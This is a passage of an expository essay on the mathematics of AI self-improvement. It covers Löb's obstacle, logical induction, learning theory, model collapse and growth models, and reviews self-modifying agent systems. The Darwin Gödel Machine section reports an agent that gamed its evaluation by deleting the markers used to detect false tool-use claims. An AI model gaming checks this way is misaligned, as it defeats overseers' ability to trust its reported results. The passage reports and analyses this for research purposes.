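An agent may not even be able to use its own notes. Suppose it finds a theorem P in a notebook where it records only what it has proved. It can conclude that P is provable (□P), but Löb's theorem blocks the step from □P to P. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent could act on □P as if it were P, without accepting □P → P as a theorem. This solves the notebook problem, but *Vingean Reflection* notes that it doesn't solve the original problem of trusting a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that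 verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes that the second agent should only prove theorems and never act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it can't change some parts of its code.

The logician Dan Willard designed "self-verifying" theories, which can prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's second theorem because they are too weak to satisfy its conditions. They take subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so they can't carry out Gödel's construction of a sentence about itself. They can still describe proofs well enough to show that, under a suitable definition of proof, none of their own proofs ends in a contradiction. But an agent that can't assume products exist would struggle to analyse ordinary programs. Consistency is also not enough to justify trust. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with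 the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent".

### Trusting a successor's probabilities

People rarely have proofs that their colleagues are reliable, but they can still consider them reliable on the whole. This suggests replacing proofs with probabilities. In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those same probabilities. The system should know its own probabilities to any desired precision:

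$$\text{if } a < \Pr(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } \Pr\big(a < \Pr(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

The hard case is a sentence G that means "the probability of G is below 1/2". If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that the probability was below 1/2 and therefore certain of G, which contradicts the 0.3. A probability of 0.7 leads to a similar contradiction. The only possible value is 1/2. The system can then be certain that the probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but never certain whether it is below 1/2, so no contradiction follows. Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities with this property exist for all sentences at once.

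However, no practical program can compute these probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the approach also leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, comes with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or disprove. For example, before computing a distant digit of π, a reasoner should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. The algorithm improves its probabilities as it finds more proofs.

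The probabilities work like prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that must choose their trades in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Any pattern in the prices' errors that such a program could exploit forever must therefore eventually disappear.

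One consequence is a form of self-trust. Write Prₙ for the probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day that a program can calculate from n. When n is large enough, roughly

$$\Pr\nolimits_n\big(\varphi \mid \Pr\nolimits_m(\varphi) > p\big) \ge p.$$

So if the reasoner learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would give the statement at least about 90% today. It can do this without knowing why its opinion will change, as the Vingean principle requires.

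This guarantee holds only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also applies to the same algorithm after it has run longer, whereas a self-improving system may want a successor with a different design. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) add in *Understanding Trust* that logical induction's early probabilities can be almost anything, and that it does not yet support the decision theory they want to use. A system can therefore have good reasons to trust its future beliefs and still not know when to trust its future actions.

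### Milawa

Some software already replaces parts of itself with improved versions that it has proved acceptable. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes one example, Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a simple proof checker and installs a series of more powerful ones. Milawa's 1,700-line core has a command called "switch" that replaces the current checker. Before a switch, the current checker must accept a proof of a "fidelity claim", which states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the original checker would accept some proof of the same formula, although perhaps a much longer one.

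The original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every small step. The second checker adds 26 shortcuts. One goes from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step, and another replaces eight steps. The proof that this second checker is faithful takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Later checkers add more powerful methods, and the eleventh can run whole sequences of automatic proof strategies as one step.

Davis and Myreen compared the checkers on one moderately difficult theorem. An attempt to write out the proof for the original checker failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its version of the proof, and the eleventh took under three minutes, though the fifth was a little slower than the fourth. The fidelity claim only prevents false acceptances, so Milawa would also install a checker that rejected everything.

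Löb's theorem doesn't stop Milawa because the fidelity claim does not mention truth. In symbols, with one box for each checker, it is

$$\Box_{\text{new}}\,\varphi \rightarrow \Box_{\text{old}}\,\varphi,$$

whereas Löb's theorem restricts proofs of □φ → φ. Milawa never has to prove that its own theorems are true. Davis and Myreen proved this separately, in another theorem prover called HOL4, for the logic, the core and the software that runs it. HOL4 can't prove that its own logic is sound, so people have to accept it on other grounds.

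Agent A at the dam could use the same method by accepting any successor that acts only when the original axioms prove the action safe. A can prove that B meets this condition. Anyone who trusts A because they trust ZFC then has just as much reason to trust B. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* applies a similar idea to a toy game in which a program must never refuse chocolate and may hand over to a successor. Program X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y would not lose in fewer steps than X would. X can therefore accept a copy of itself, because the copy obviously wouldn't lose sooner than X. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, X and its successors never lose, though X doesn't have to prove this.

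This method, however, can't approve a successor that adopts stronger axioms. The project's page, *Milawa*, explains that all the later checkers accept only the same formulas as the first, so Milawa gains speed but no new theorems. Speed is still very valuable, as the long search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

A limit on the length of proofs also removes Löb's obstacle, much as a time limit lets the gates of Moser and colleagues work. For any sentence P, ZFC can prove "if P has a ZFC proof shorter than a million symbols, then P is true". In principle, it can do so by checking every proof below that length. If one of them proves P, then ZFC proves P, and if none does, the condition is false, so the whole statement holds. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, but sometimes there is a shorter way to prove the result. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that systems such as Peano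 arithmetic can prove that they have no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols, and that the length of this proof grows only as a power of n. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires only that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period.

### Agents with no reason to change themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. They study agents that maximize expected utility, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

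Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about an agent that chooses in advance a complete plan for every situation. The theorem assumes that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan then produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance doesn't need to trust its later decisions.

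A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, its best choice is red, so it can end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

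The main theorem rules out such failures by assumption and allows each self-modification to change the agent's response to only one situation. Under these conditions, the agent has no reason to modify itself, even if it can't predict its later actions. It must still know how good its later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent's estimate is off by a small amount, no self-modification looks better than staying unchanged by more than that amount. For the agent to trust itself fully in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero as it learns, for all possible modifications together.

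These theorems address stability but not improvement, because their agents always choose the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that takes, and so would gain little from a more capable successor. The harder case is an agent that knows its own reasoning is limited and wants to hand over to a better successor.

### Is the missing theory new mathematics?

The problem of trusting a successor provides the strongest argument so far that self-improvement needs new mathematics, because there is no satisfactory general theory of when a limited reasoner is justified in relying on a more capable one. Such a theory would have to cover successors with new axioms, designs and evidence, which Milawa's method does not handle.

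But this would be new mathematics in the way probability theory was in the seventeenth century, and nothing so far suggests that it has to replace classical logic or set theory. The proposals above are all stated in ordinary mathematics. Fallenstein's sequence consists of classical systems, Christiano and his co-authors define their probabilities over classical logic, and Garrabrant and his co-authors analyse their logical induction algorithm with standard theorems about computation. Even Willard's systems use classical logic, though with weaker axioms about numbers.

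*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) comes closest to an exception. It examines the logics that economists and computer scientists commonly use to model knowledge and belief. One usual assumption is that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also reason about sentences that refer to its own knowledge, an argument like Löb's leads to a contradiction. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid the contradiction by changing the rules for what an agent knows and believes. These changes don't require a new foundation for mathematics, and logicians routinely study such systems with ordinary set theory.

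A system also doesn't need a theory of justified trust to improve itself. The Löbian obstacle stops an agent that requires proof that its successor is reliable, but not one that tests the successor and accepts some risk. The theory matters more to people who want a guarantee than to the system itself, especially once an AI starts to change the process that selects its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that any guarantee for the old process must then be checked again, because the new process might relax the standards for acceptance. The survey lists as an open question whether safeguards in systems based on language models can last through a long series of such changes.

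## What a system gains by learning instead of deducing

Step 2 of the argument against the singularity was that a formal system's axioms and rules fix everything it can derive. A learner's conclusions also depend on its data, so the same program can learn to write Finnish or play chess. A defender of step 2 can reply that the fixed program still determines what the learner could conclude from any possible data. Learning theory studies how much this limits the learner.

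### Right in the end, without knowing when

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an endless stream of examples that eventually includes every member of a hidden set. The learner guesses the set after each example. It "identifies the set in the limit" if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right one.

Suppose the hidden set consists of all the multiples of some number. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of everything it has seen. After 12 it guesses the multiples of 12, after 18 the multiples of 6, and after 20 the even numbers. If the even numbers are the right answer, it never changes its guess again. But it can't know that it has finished, because the next example might be an odd number such as 35.

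Gold and Hilary Putnam had independently applied the same idea to computation in 1965. Putnam's "trial-and-error predicates" are the yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem, that a program always ends up answering correctly if it can revise its answers, as Burgin's inductive Turing machines can.

The method also works for questions with numerical answers, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of a given text, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No ordinary program can always compute this. If one could, a program under a million bits could use it to find and print the first text that no program under a million bits prints, which is a contradiction. A revising program can start with the length of a program that contains the text, run all shorter programs in parallel, and lower its answer whenever a shorter one prints the text. It can lower its answer only finitely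 many times, so it ends up right. But it can't confirm that an answer is final, because some shorter program may still be running.

The limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959, describes exactly which questions this method can answer. A revising program can eventually settle on the right answer in every case of a question if and only if an ordinary program could decide the question by looking up answers to the halting problem. Revising programs cannot do this for some questions, such as whether a given program halts on every input.

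Learning has limits too. Gold proved that no learner can identify, from examples alone, every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. A teacher can keep showing the learner 1 until it guesses {1}, then 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The teacher eventually shows every whole number, but the learner never stops changing its guess. The proof doesn't assume that the learner is a program, so a machine that could compute more than a Turing machine would fail too.

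### A definition of a general learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose hypotheses are all possible programs. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A program that keeps doubling predicts 32. A longer program, which counts the pieces into which lines between points on a circle can cut it, predicts 31. Solomonoff's method gives weight to both, but every extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits longer counts about a million times less. The total weight behind a sequence x is

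$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The learner predicts each possible continuation in proportion to its weight.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 how well this works for a sequence of zeros and ones produced by any computable process, including a random one with computable probabilities. If the shortest description of the process has K bits, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most K·ln(2)/2. For a 1,000-bit description, this limit is about 347, so on average fewer than 35,000 predictions will ever be off by more than ten percentage points.

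The weights are uncomputable because no program can determine in general which programs still running will eventually print x. A program can approach the weights by revising its estimates, but it can't compute how close those estimates are. In 1963 Putnam had found a more basic obstacle, which is that every computable predictor gets every step of some computable sequence wrong. A programmer can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, choosing the opposite of whichever outcome it gives the higher probability.

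So no computer can run a perfect general learner. No computable learner is the best one either, since a programmer can always build another that also handles the sequence the first one fails on. The new learner fails on another sequence, so these improvements never run out, although many would be useless in practice.

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in 2000. His agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a reward after each action and chooses

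$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-|q|}.$$

Here eₜ is the observation and reward at step t, rₜ is the reward alone, and m is the last step. The rightmost sum weighs every program q that would respond to the agent's actions with those observations and rewards. The rest of the formula picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming the agent also chooses well later.

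AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason Solomonoff's weights are. Hutter defined a version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps, but it takes about t·2^l steps per action. AIXI also doesn't describe self-improvement. It computes outside the world it acts on, so none of its hypotheses is about a change to its code. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of programming language, which determines which programs are short, can keep AIXI from exploring enough to ever learn.

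Even so, one fixed formula in classical mathematics defines a learner that covers every environment a computer could simulate. A fixed starting point therefore need not exclude any computable hypothesis, which answers the defender of step 2. Engineers lack an approximation of this learner that is practical to run, but defining it requires no new logic.

### How much data a guarantee takes

Gold set no limit on how many examples a learner could need before settling on a correct rule. Leslie Valiant added one in 1984 with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A family of rules is PAC-learnable if, for every error rate ε and failure probability δ, the learner can use some fixed number of random examples to find a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work however the examples are distributed.

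Suppose the right rule is one of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, more than any computer could list, and the learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples. A rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time fits all m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. The probability that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore below 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.99^m, which is less than 1% when m is 7,400. With that many examples, the learner has a better than 99% chance of picking a rule that is wrong at most 1% of the time.

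This count doesn't work for infinite families, so Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured them differently. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, one family labels points on a line by whether a quadratic is positive or negative there. Its rules can give any three points all eight combinations of labels. They can't label four points plus, minus, plus, minus in order along the line, because that needs three changes of sign and a quadratic has at most two. The family's VC dimension is therefore 3.

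If the family contains a perfect rule and has VC dimension d, a standard result from 1989 says that it is enough to have

$$m \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\;\; \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples. For 10% error and 95% confidence, quadratics need about 1,700. Polynomials of degree up to 299 have VC dimension 300, and the formula gives about 169,000. Polynomials of unlimited degree can fit any labels on any number of points, so their VC dimension is infinite and no number of examples is always enough.

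### When self-modification destroys the guarantee

An agent that keeps enlarging its own models could drift from the first situation into the last. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that PAC learning remains possible if and only if the set of all rules the agent could ever come to use, through modifications it would accept, has a finite VC dimension. (They later retitled the paper *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, the title used above, where its rule for accepting edits is one of the gates.)

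The first version of the paper required only that the VC dimension of each family the agent might adopt stay below a common limit. That isn't enough, because an agent could move between families that each contain a single rule, and so have VC dimension 0, but together contain every possible rule. The current version fixes this by applying the limit to the union of all the families.

Wang and colleagues also describe how an agent might lose the guarantee through edits that each look like progress. Suppose the agent can always find an edit that raises its VC dimension by at least one without fitting its data any worse, and its utility function slightly rewards capacity. Each edit then provably raises utility, so the agent keeps accepting edits forever and its capacity grows without limit. The proof relies heavily on the reward for capacity, which a sensible designer would leave out. But an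 agent that permits growth without rewarding it can lose the guarantee in the same way.

Neither a better training algorithm nor stronger hardware restores it. Wang and colleagues show that even a computer with supposedly non-classical powers, beyond those of a Turing machine, would not reduce the number of examples needed to learn a given family.

The theorem limits what a designer can guarantee beforehand, but it leaves open-ended learning possible. An agent might try quadratics first and allow higher degrees only as its data accumulate. With a suitable penalty for complexity, it will eventually learn any polynomial rule, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need, since that depends on the unknown degree. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed this method in the 1970s, and Wang and colleagues likewise suggest raising the limit on capacity as the amount of data grows.

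It is also a worst-case result. As the paper acknowledges, large neural networks often do well with far fewer examples than the VC formula requires. The paper's first version reported a simulation in which an agent with unlimited growth ended with a test loss of 0.409, against 0.350 for one with a cap. The current version omits this simulation, which showed a modest increase in loss but no collapse.

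### Training on one's own output

An AI that had used up the available human writing could train on text it wrote itself. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that this leads to decay instead of a singularity. In his model, the training data for each new version are a mixture,

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t,$$

where P is the distribution of real data, Qₜ is the output of the current version, and αₜ is the share of training signal from outside. The new version learns to imitate the mixture.

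If αₜ is zero, variety disappears. Suppose a model uses 100 words equally often and its successor learns from a random sample of 100 words from the model's output. On average, about 37 of the words are missing from the sample, so the successor never uses them and no later version can recover them. Further rounds lose more words until only one is left. Zenil's second result is that if αₜ shrinks towards zero, small errors in each round add up like the steps of a random walk, because too little real data remains to correct them.

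Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2024 by training successive versions of a small language model, each on the previous version's output. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

Zenil also uses information theory to argue that a model can't learn anything more about the world from its own samples. This is true, but like the Kolmogorov bound, the argument leaves out what a system gains by computing.

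A falling share of real data is also less dangerous than the model implies. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome changes if developers keep all earlier data and add new synthetic data each round. The real share still tends to zero, but in linear regression, the case they could analyse exactly, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times its initial value. Zenil's equation doesn't cover this accumulation of data because it mixes real data with the output of the latest version only.

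The more important question is whether a self-improving AI would lack an outside signal. Zenil thinks the usual singularity stories imply this, since they describe systems that need less and less human help. But his definition of an outside signal includes feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and judgments from an independent checker, so an AI could work without people and still get a signal by running experiments. Zenil says plainly that his results don't cover systems with a lasting outside signal, though some readers missed this. An essay published by Web Directions describes a blog post that presented the paper as proof that AI can't improve itself, and criticizes such headlines for spreading without the paper's assumptions.

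### What a checker adds

If a model writes proofs and trains only on those that Lean accepts, its training data differ systematically from its usual output because they exclude the failed proofs. The same is true of training on programs that pass their tests or on winning moves in a game. Zenil's equation describes copying and has no term for this kind of selection.

The checker does not have to be perfect. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and, at random, 10% of wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then correct. If the next version reproduces that mixture and the process repeats, the share of correct answers rises to 90% and then to almost 99%.

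Systematic errors are much more dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the answers exploit a loophole that the checker always misses, and that it rejects all other wrong answers. After one round, correct answers outnumber the exploits nine to one. But each round the checker still rejects a tenth of the correct answers and none of the exploits, so after 22 rounds the exploits are in the majority. Zenil is right to warn about this, and about checkers that are models trained on the system's output. He accepts that his impossibility results don't apply where a formal, executable environment determines what is true, but doubts that such checkers exist for open-ended subjects.

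Within mathematics and programming, that exception is already very large. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model write and solve its own programming puzzles, with a Python interpreter to check the answers. Without any human-written puzzles, the model improved by about ten percentage points on average across standard tests of coding and mathematics, though it had already learned from a great deal of human text.

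A model can also gain from checking its own work, provided that it judges answers better than it produces them. Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in 2024 for several families of language models. On mathematical problems, the gap generally grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. On questions of fact there was little or no gap, since a model that doesn't know a date can't check one either. Self-checking therefore gets something from a model that plain imitation doesn't, but in these experiments the gains mostly ended after two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

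A revised version of Zenil's paper includes an experiment. A program had to discover 48 hidden rules for producing sequences of zeros and ones, starting with eight digits of each sequence. In each of 14 rounds, it added one digit to its evidence, either from its current hypothesis or from the true sequence.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
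| Its own hypothesis | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true sequence, where its hypotheses disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three cases, the program's hypotheses always agreed with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement was not evidence of progress. However, the "verifier" in this experiment revealed the right digit, which makes it more a source of new data than a checker of finished answers. Its success is therefore unsurprising.

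### Whether language models need symbolic models

Zenil's remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system searches for short programs or equations that could have produced its data and then tests their predictions. He argues that training a model to predict text doesn't by itself make it a Solomonoff-style learner.

To test this, he had 26 versions of openly available language models predict sequences made up of three different digits, and compared them with a simple method that mostly counts how often each digit has appeared. He measured loss in bits, so giving the correct digit a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and 1/4 adds two. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives the counting method a tenth of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. Every language model fell further behind than that on its worst 24-digit sequence, and the median model fell 36.5 bits behind. On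 longer sequences, three of the better models settled at a roughly constant distance behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight on counting would. The result is weak evidence about how far language models can improve, because the largest model had only 35 billion parameters and bare digits are an odd test for a system trained on text.

Another experiment gave several methods only the first 16 digits of each hidden sequence. Searching a larger set of programs improved predictions without any new data. A search that favoured short programs reached 65% accuracy, against 54% for a small neural network. However, the network had to learn from the 16 digits alone, while the search could choose from 11,250 rules that included the right one. A search that gave equal weight to every rule that fit the digits reached 75%, so on average the preference for short programs doesn't explain the search's advantage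 over the network.

Even if Zenil is right about the remedy, it belongs to classical mathematics, because it rests on Turing machines, Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's probabilities. In the revised paper, a neural network can also propose the programs. A language model already does a version of this when it writes code to explain some data and then runs it.

### Learners that choose their own data

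There is still no theory of a learner that changes its hypotheses and its data at the same time. The theorems of Wang and colleagues assume random, independent examples from a source that never changes. An agent that sets its own exercises violates this assumption, because the examples it sees next depend on its current hypotheses. Statisticians have methods for parts of the problem, such as bounds for data that arrive in sequence and ways to reuse a test set safely, but nobody has combined them into a general guarantee for agents that rewrite themselves.

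Such a guarantee would also need a usable measure of capacity. Two changes that are harmless separately, such as a new architecture and a new set of tools, may together allow far more rules than either does alone, and there is no general way to compute a good limit for the combination. The agent can also edit its own safeguards, but Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent can't alter the procedure that enforces the limit, or if every alteration provably keeps the limit in force.

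## Improvement by testing, and how fast it compounds

Engineers now build systems that improve their own code without such a guarantee. These systems try a change, measure the result and keep what looks useful, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would make a change only after proving it useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with scores on programming benchmarks. Their system breeds coding agents, each of which is a language model plus a Python program that gives the model its tools and working methods. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can edit its own Python program, including the tools it uses for editing. The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

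1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the likeliest parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent write the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
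5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were ordinary good engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. The features also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had never used. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

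Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it disabled. When the original agent did all the rewriting, so that improvements to the agents did not improve the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off its line of descent.

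So better agents helped produce better agents, but only within limits that people had set. The researchers fixed the language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents. They leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. In a side experiment, they asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect such claims. Any limited test can have this kind of loophole.

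### Systems that change more than their own tools

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, improves existing programs. Users mark the parts it may change and write a second program that scores each result. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, and a database stores the promising versions as starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

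AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini into smaller ones, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It thus sped up the training of the models it runs on. Automatic tests suit this kind of work because the new code only has to give the same answers in less time. But the feedback was weak, since halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training also doesn't by itself make a model more capable, though a company can use the saved time to train the model further.

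Later systems let agents change more, or select more carefully which agents to build on. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This corrects a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses an agent's high score as a sign that it will be good at improving itself. An agent can be good at fixing other people's software and still produce poor successors. Here too, people supply the language model and the benchmark, and the agents edit their own code.

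Hyperagents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, so the system can change how it looks for improvements. It made progress in several fields, not just programming. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes such systems as fully open-ended. That seems too strong while people choose the tasks and how to score them, since a system with a fixed set of tasks can run out of things to improve.

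### Agents inside the AI companies

The most capable agents work inside AI companies, where they help build the models that will replace them. They write code, run experiments and watch training runs for problems. According to OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

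OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up in November, estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

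OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they started to hand over harder ones. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

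Uneven success matters because the work agents can't do limits how much they can speed up a whole project. Suppose agents did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The project would take a fifth as long, and improving the agents would not shorten it further unless they took over some of the remaining work. OpenAI expects this pattern, and says that computing power is another limit that may become more important as agents remove the others.

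### The growth equation

Whether improvements add up to an explosion depends on how much each one speeds up the next. A simple model represents a system's capability by a single number I and assumes that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,p}.$$

The left side is the rate of improvement. The constant c sets the overall pace, and p sets the strength of the feedback. If p = 0, capability has no effect on the rate. If p = 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate, and if p = 2, doubling the capability quadruples it.

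To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^p and integrate. Writing I₀ for the starting capability, this gives

$$I(t) = \big(I_0^{\,1-p} + (1-p)\,c\,t\big)^{\frac{1}{1-p}} \;\;\text{if } p \neq 1, \qquad I(t) = I_0\,e^{ct} \;\;\text{if } p = 1.$$

If p is between 0 and 1, the expression in the large brackets keeps growing and so does I, though more slowly than any exponential in the long run. If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative, so the brackets shrink. They reach zero at time

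$$t^* = \frac{I_0^{\,1-p}}{(p-1)\,c},$$

and as they do, I grows beyond every limit. The table shows three cases with I₀ = 1 and c = 1 per year.

| p | I(t) | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 2 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.80 | 4 | Rises by 41% each time |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 6.69 | 7.39 | Always 0.69 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | Infinite | Falls by 29% each time |

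With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years, the next 0.41 and the one after that 0.29. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years for the same reason that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

This is a mathematical singularity, and it needs nothing beyond standard calculus. It can't happen physically, because a real process would depart from the equation before reaching infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this type, with p close to 2, to historical estimates of the world's population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population's actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and there were a little over eight billion people on that day.

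AI would depart from the curve too. Suppose p = 1.5, but no doubling can take less than a month because a training run takes that long. The process would follow the curve for six doublings, to 64 times its starting level, and then fall behind. But if it kept doubling every month, it would still grow more than 4,000-fold in the following year. The impossibility of infinite growth is therefore a weak argument against a singularity in Good's sense.

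### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists can connect p to data by separating two effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing, and let E be the amount of research effort. A common model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much.

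Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E turns the model into the growth equation with

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

Growth is explosive if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

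Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as in the early 1970s. People often cite this, correctly, as evidence that research has diminishing returns, but diminishing returns can still be high enough for an explosion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times over the same period, while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which puts r at about 5 for chips.

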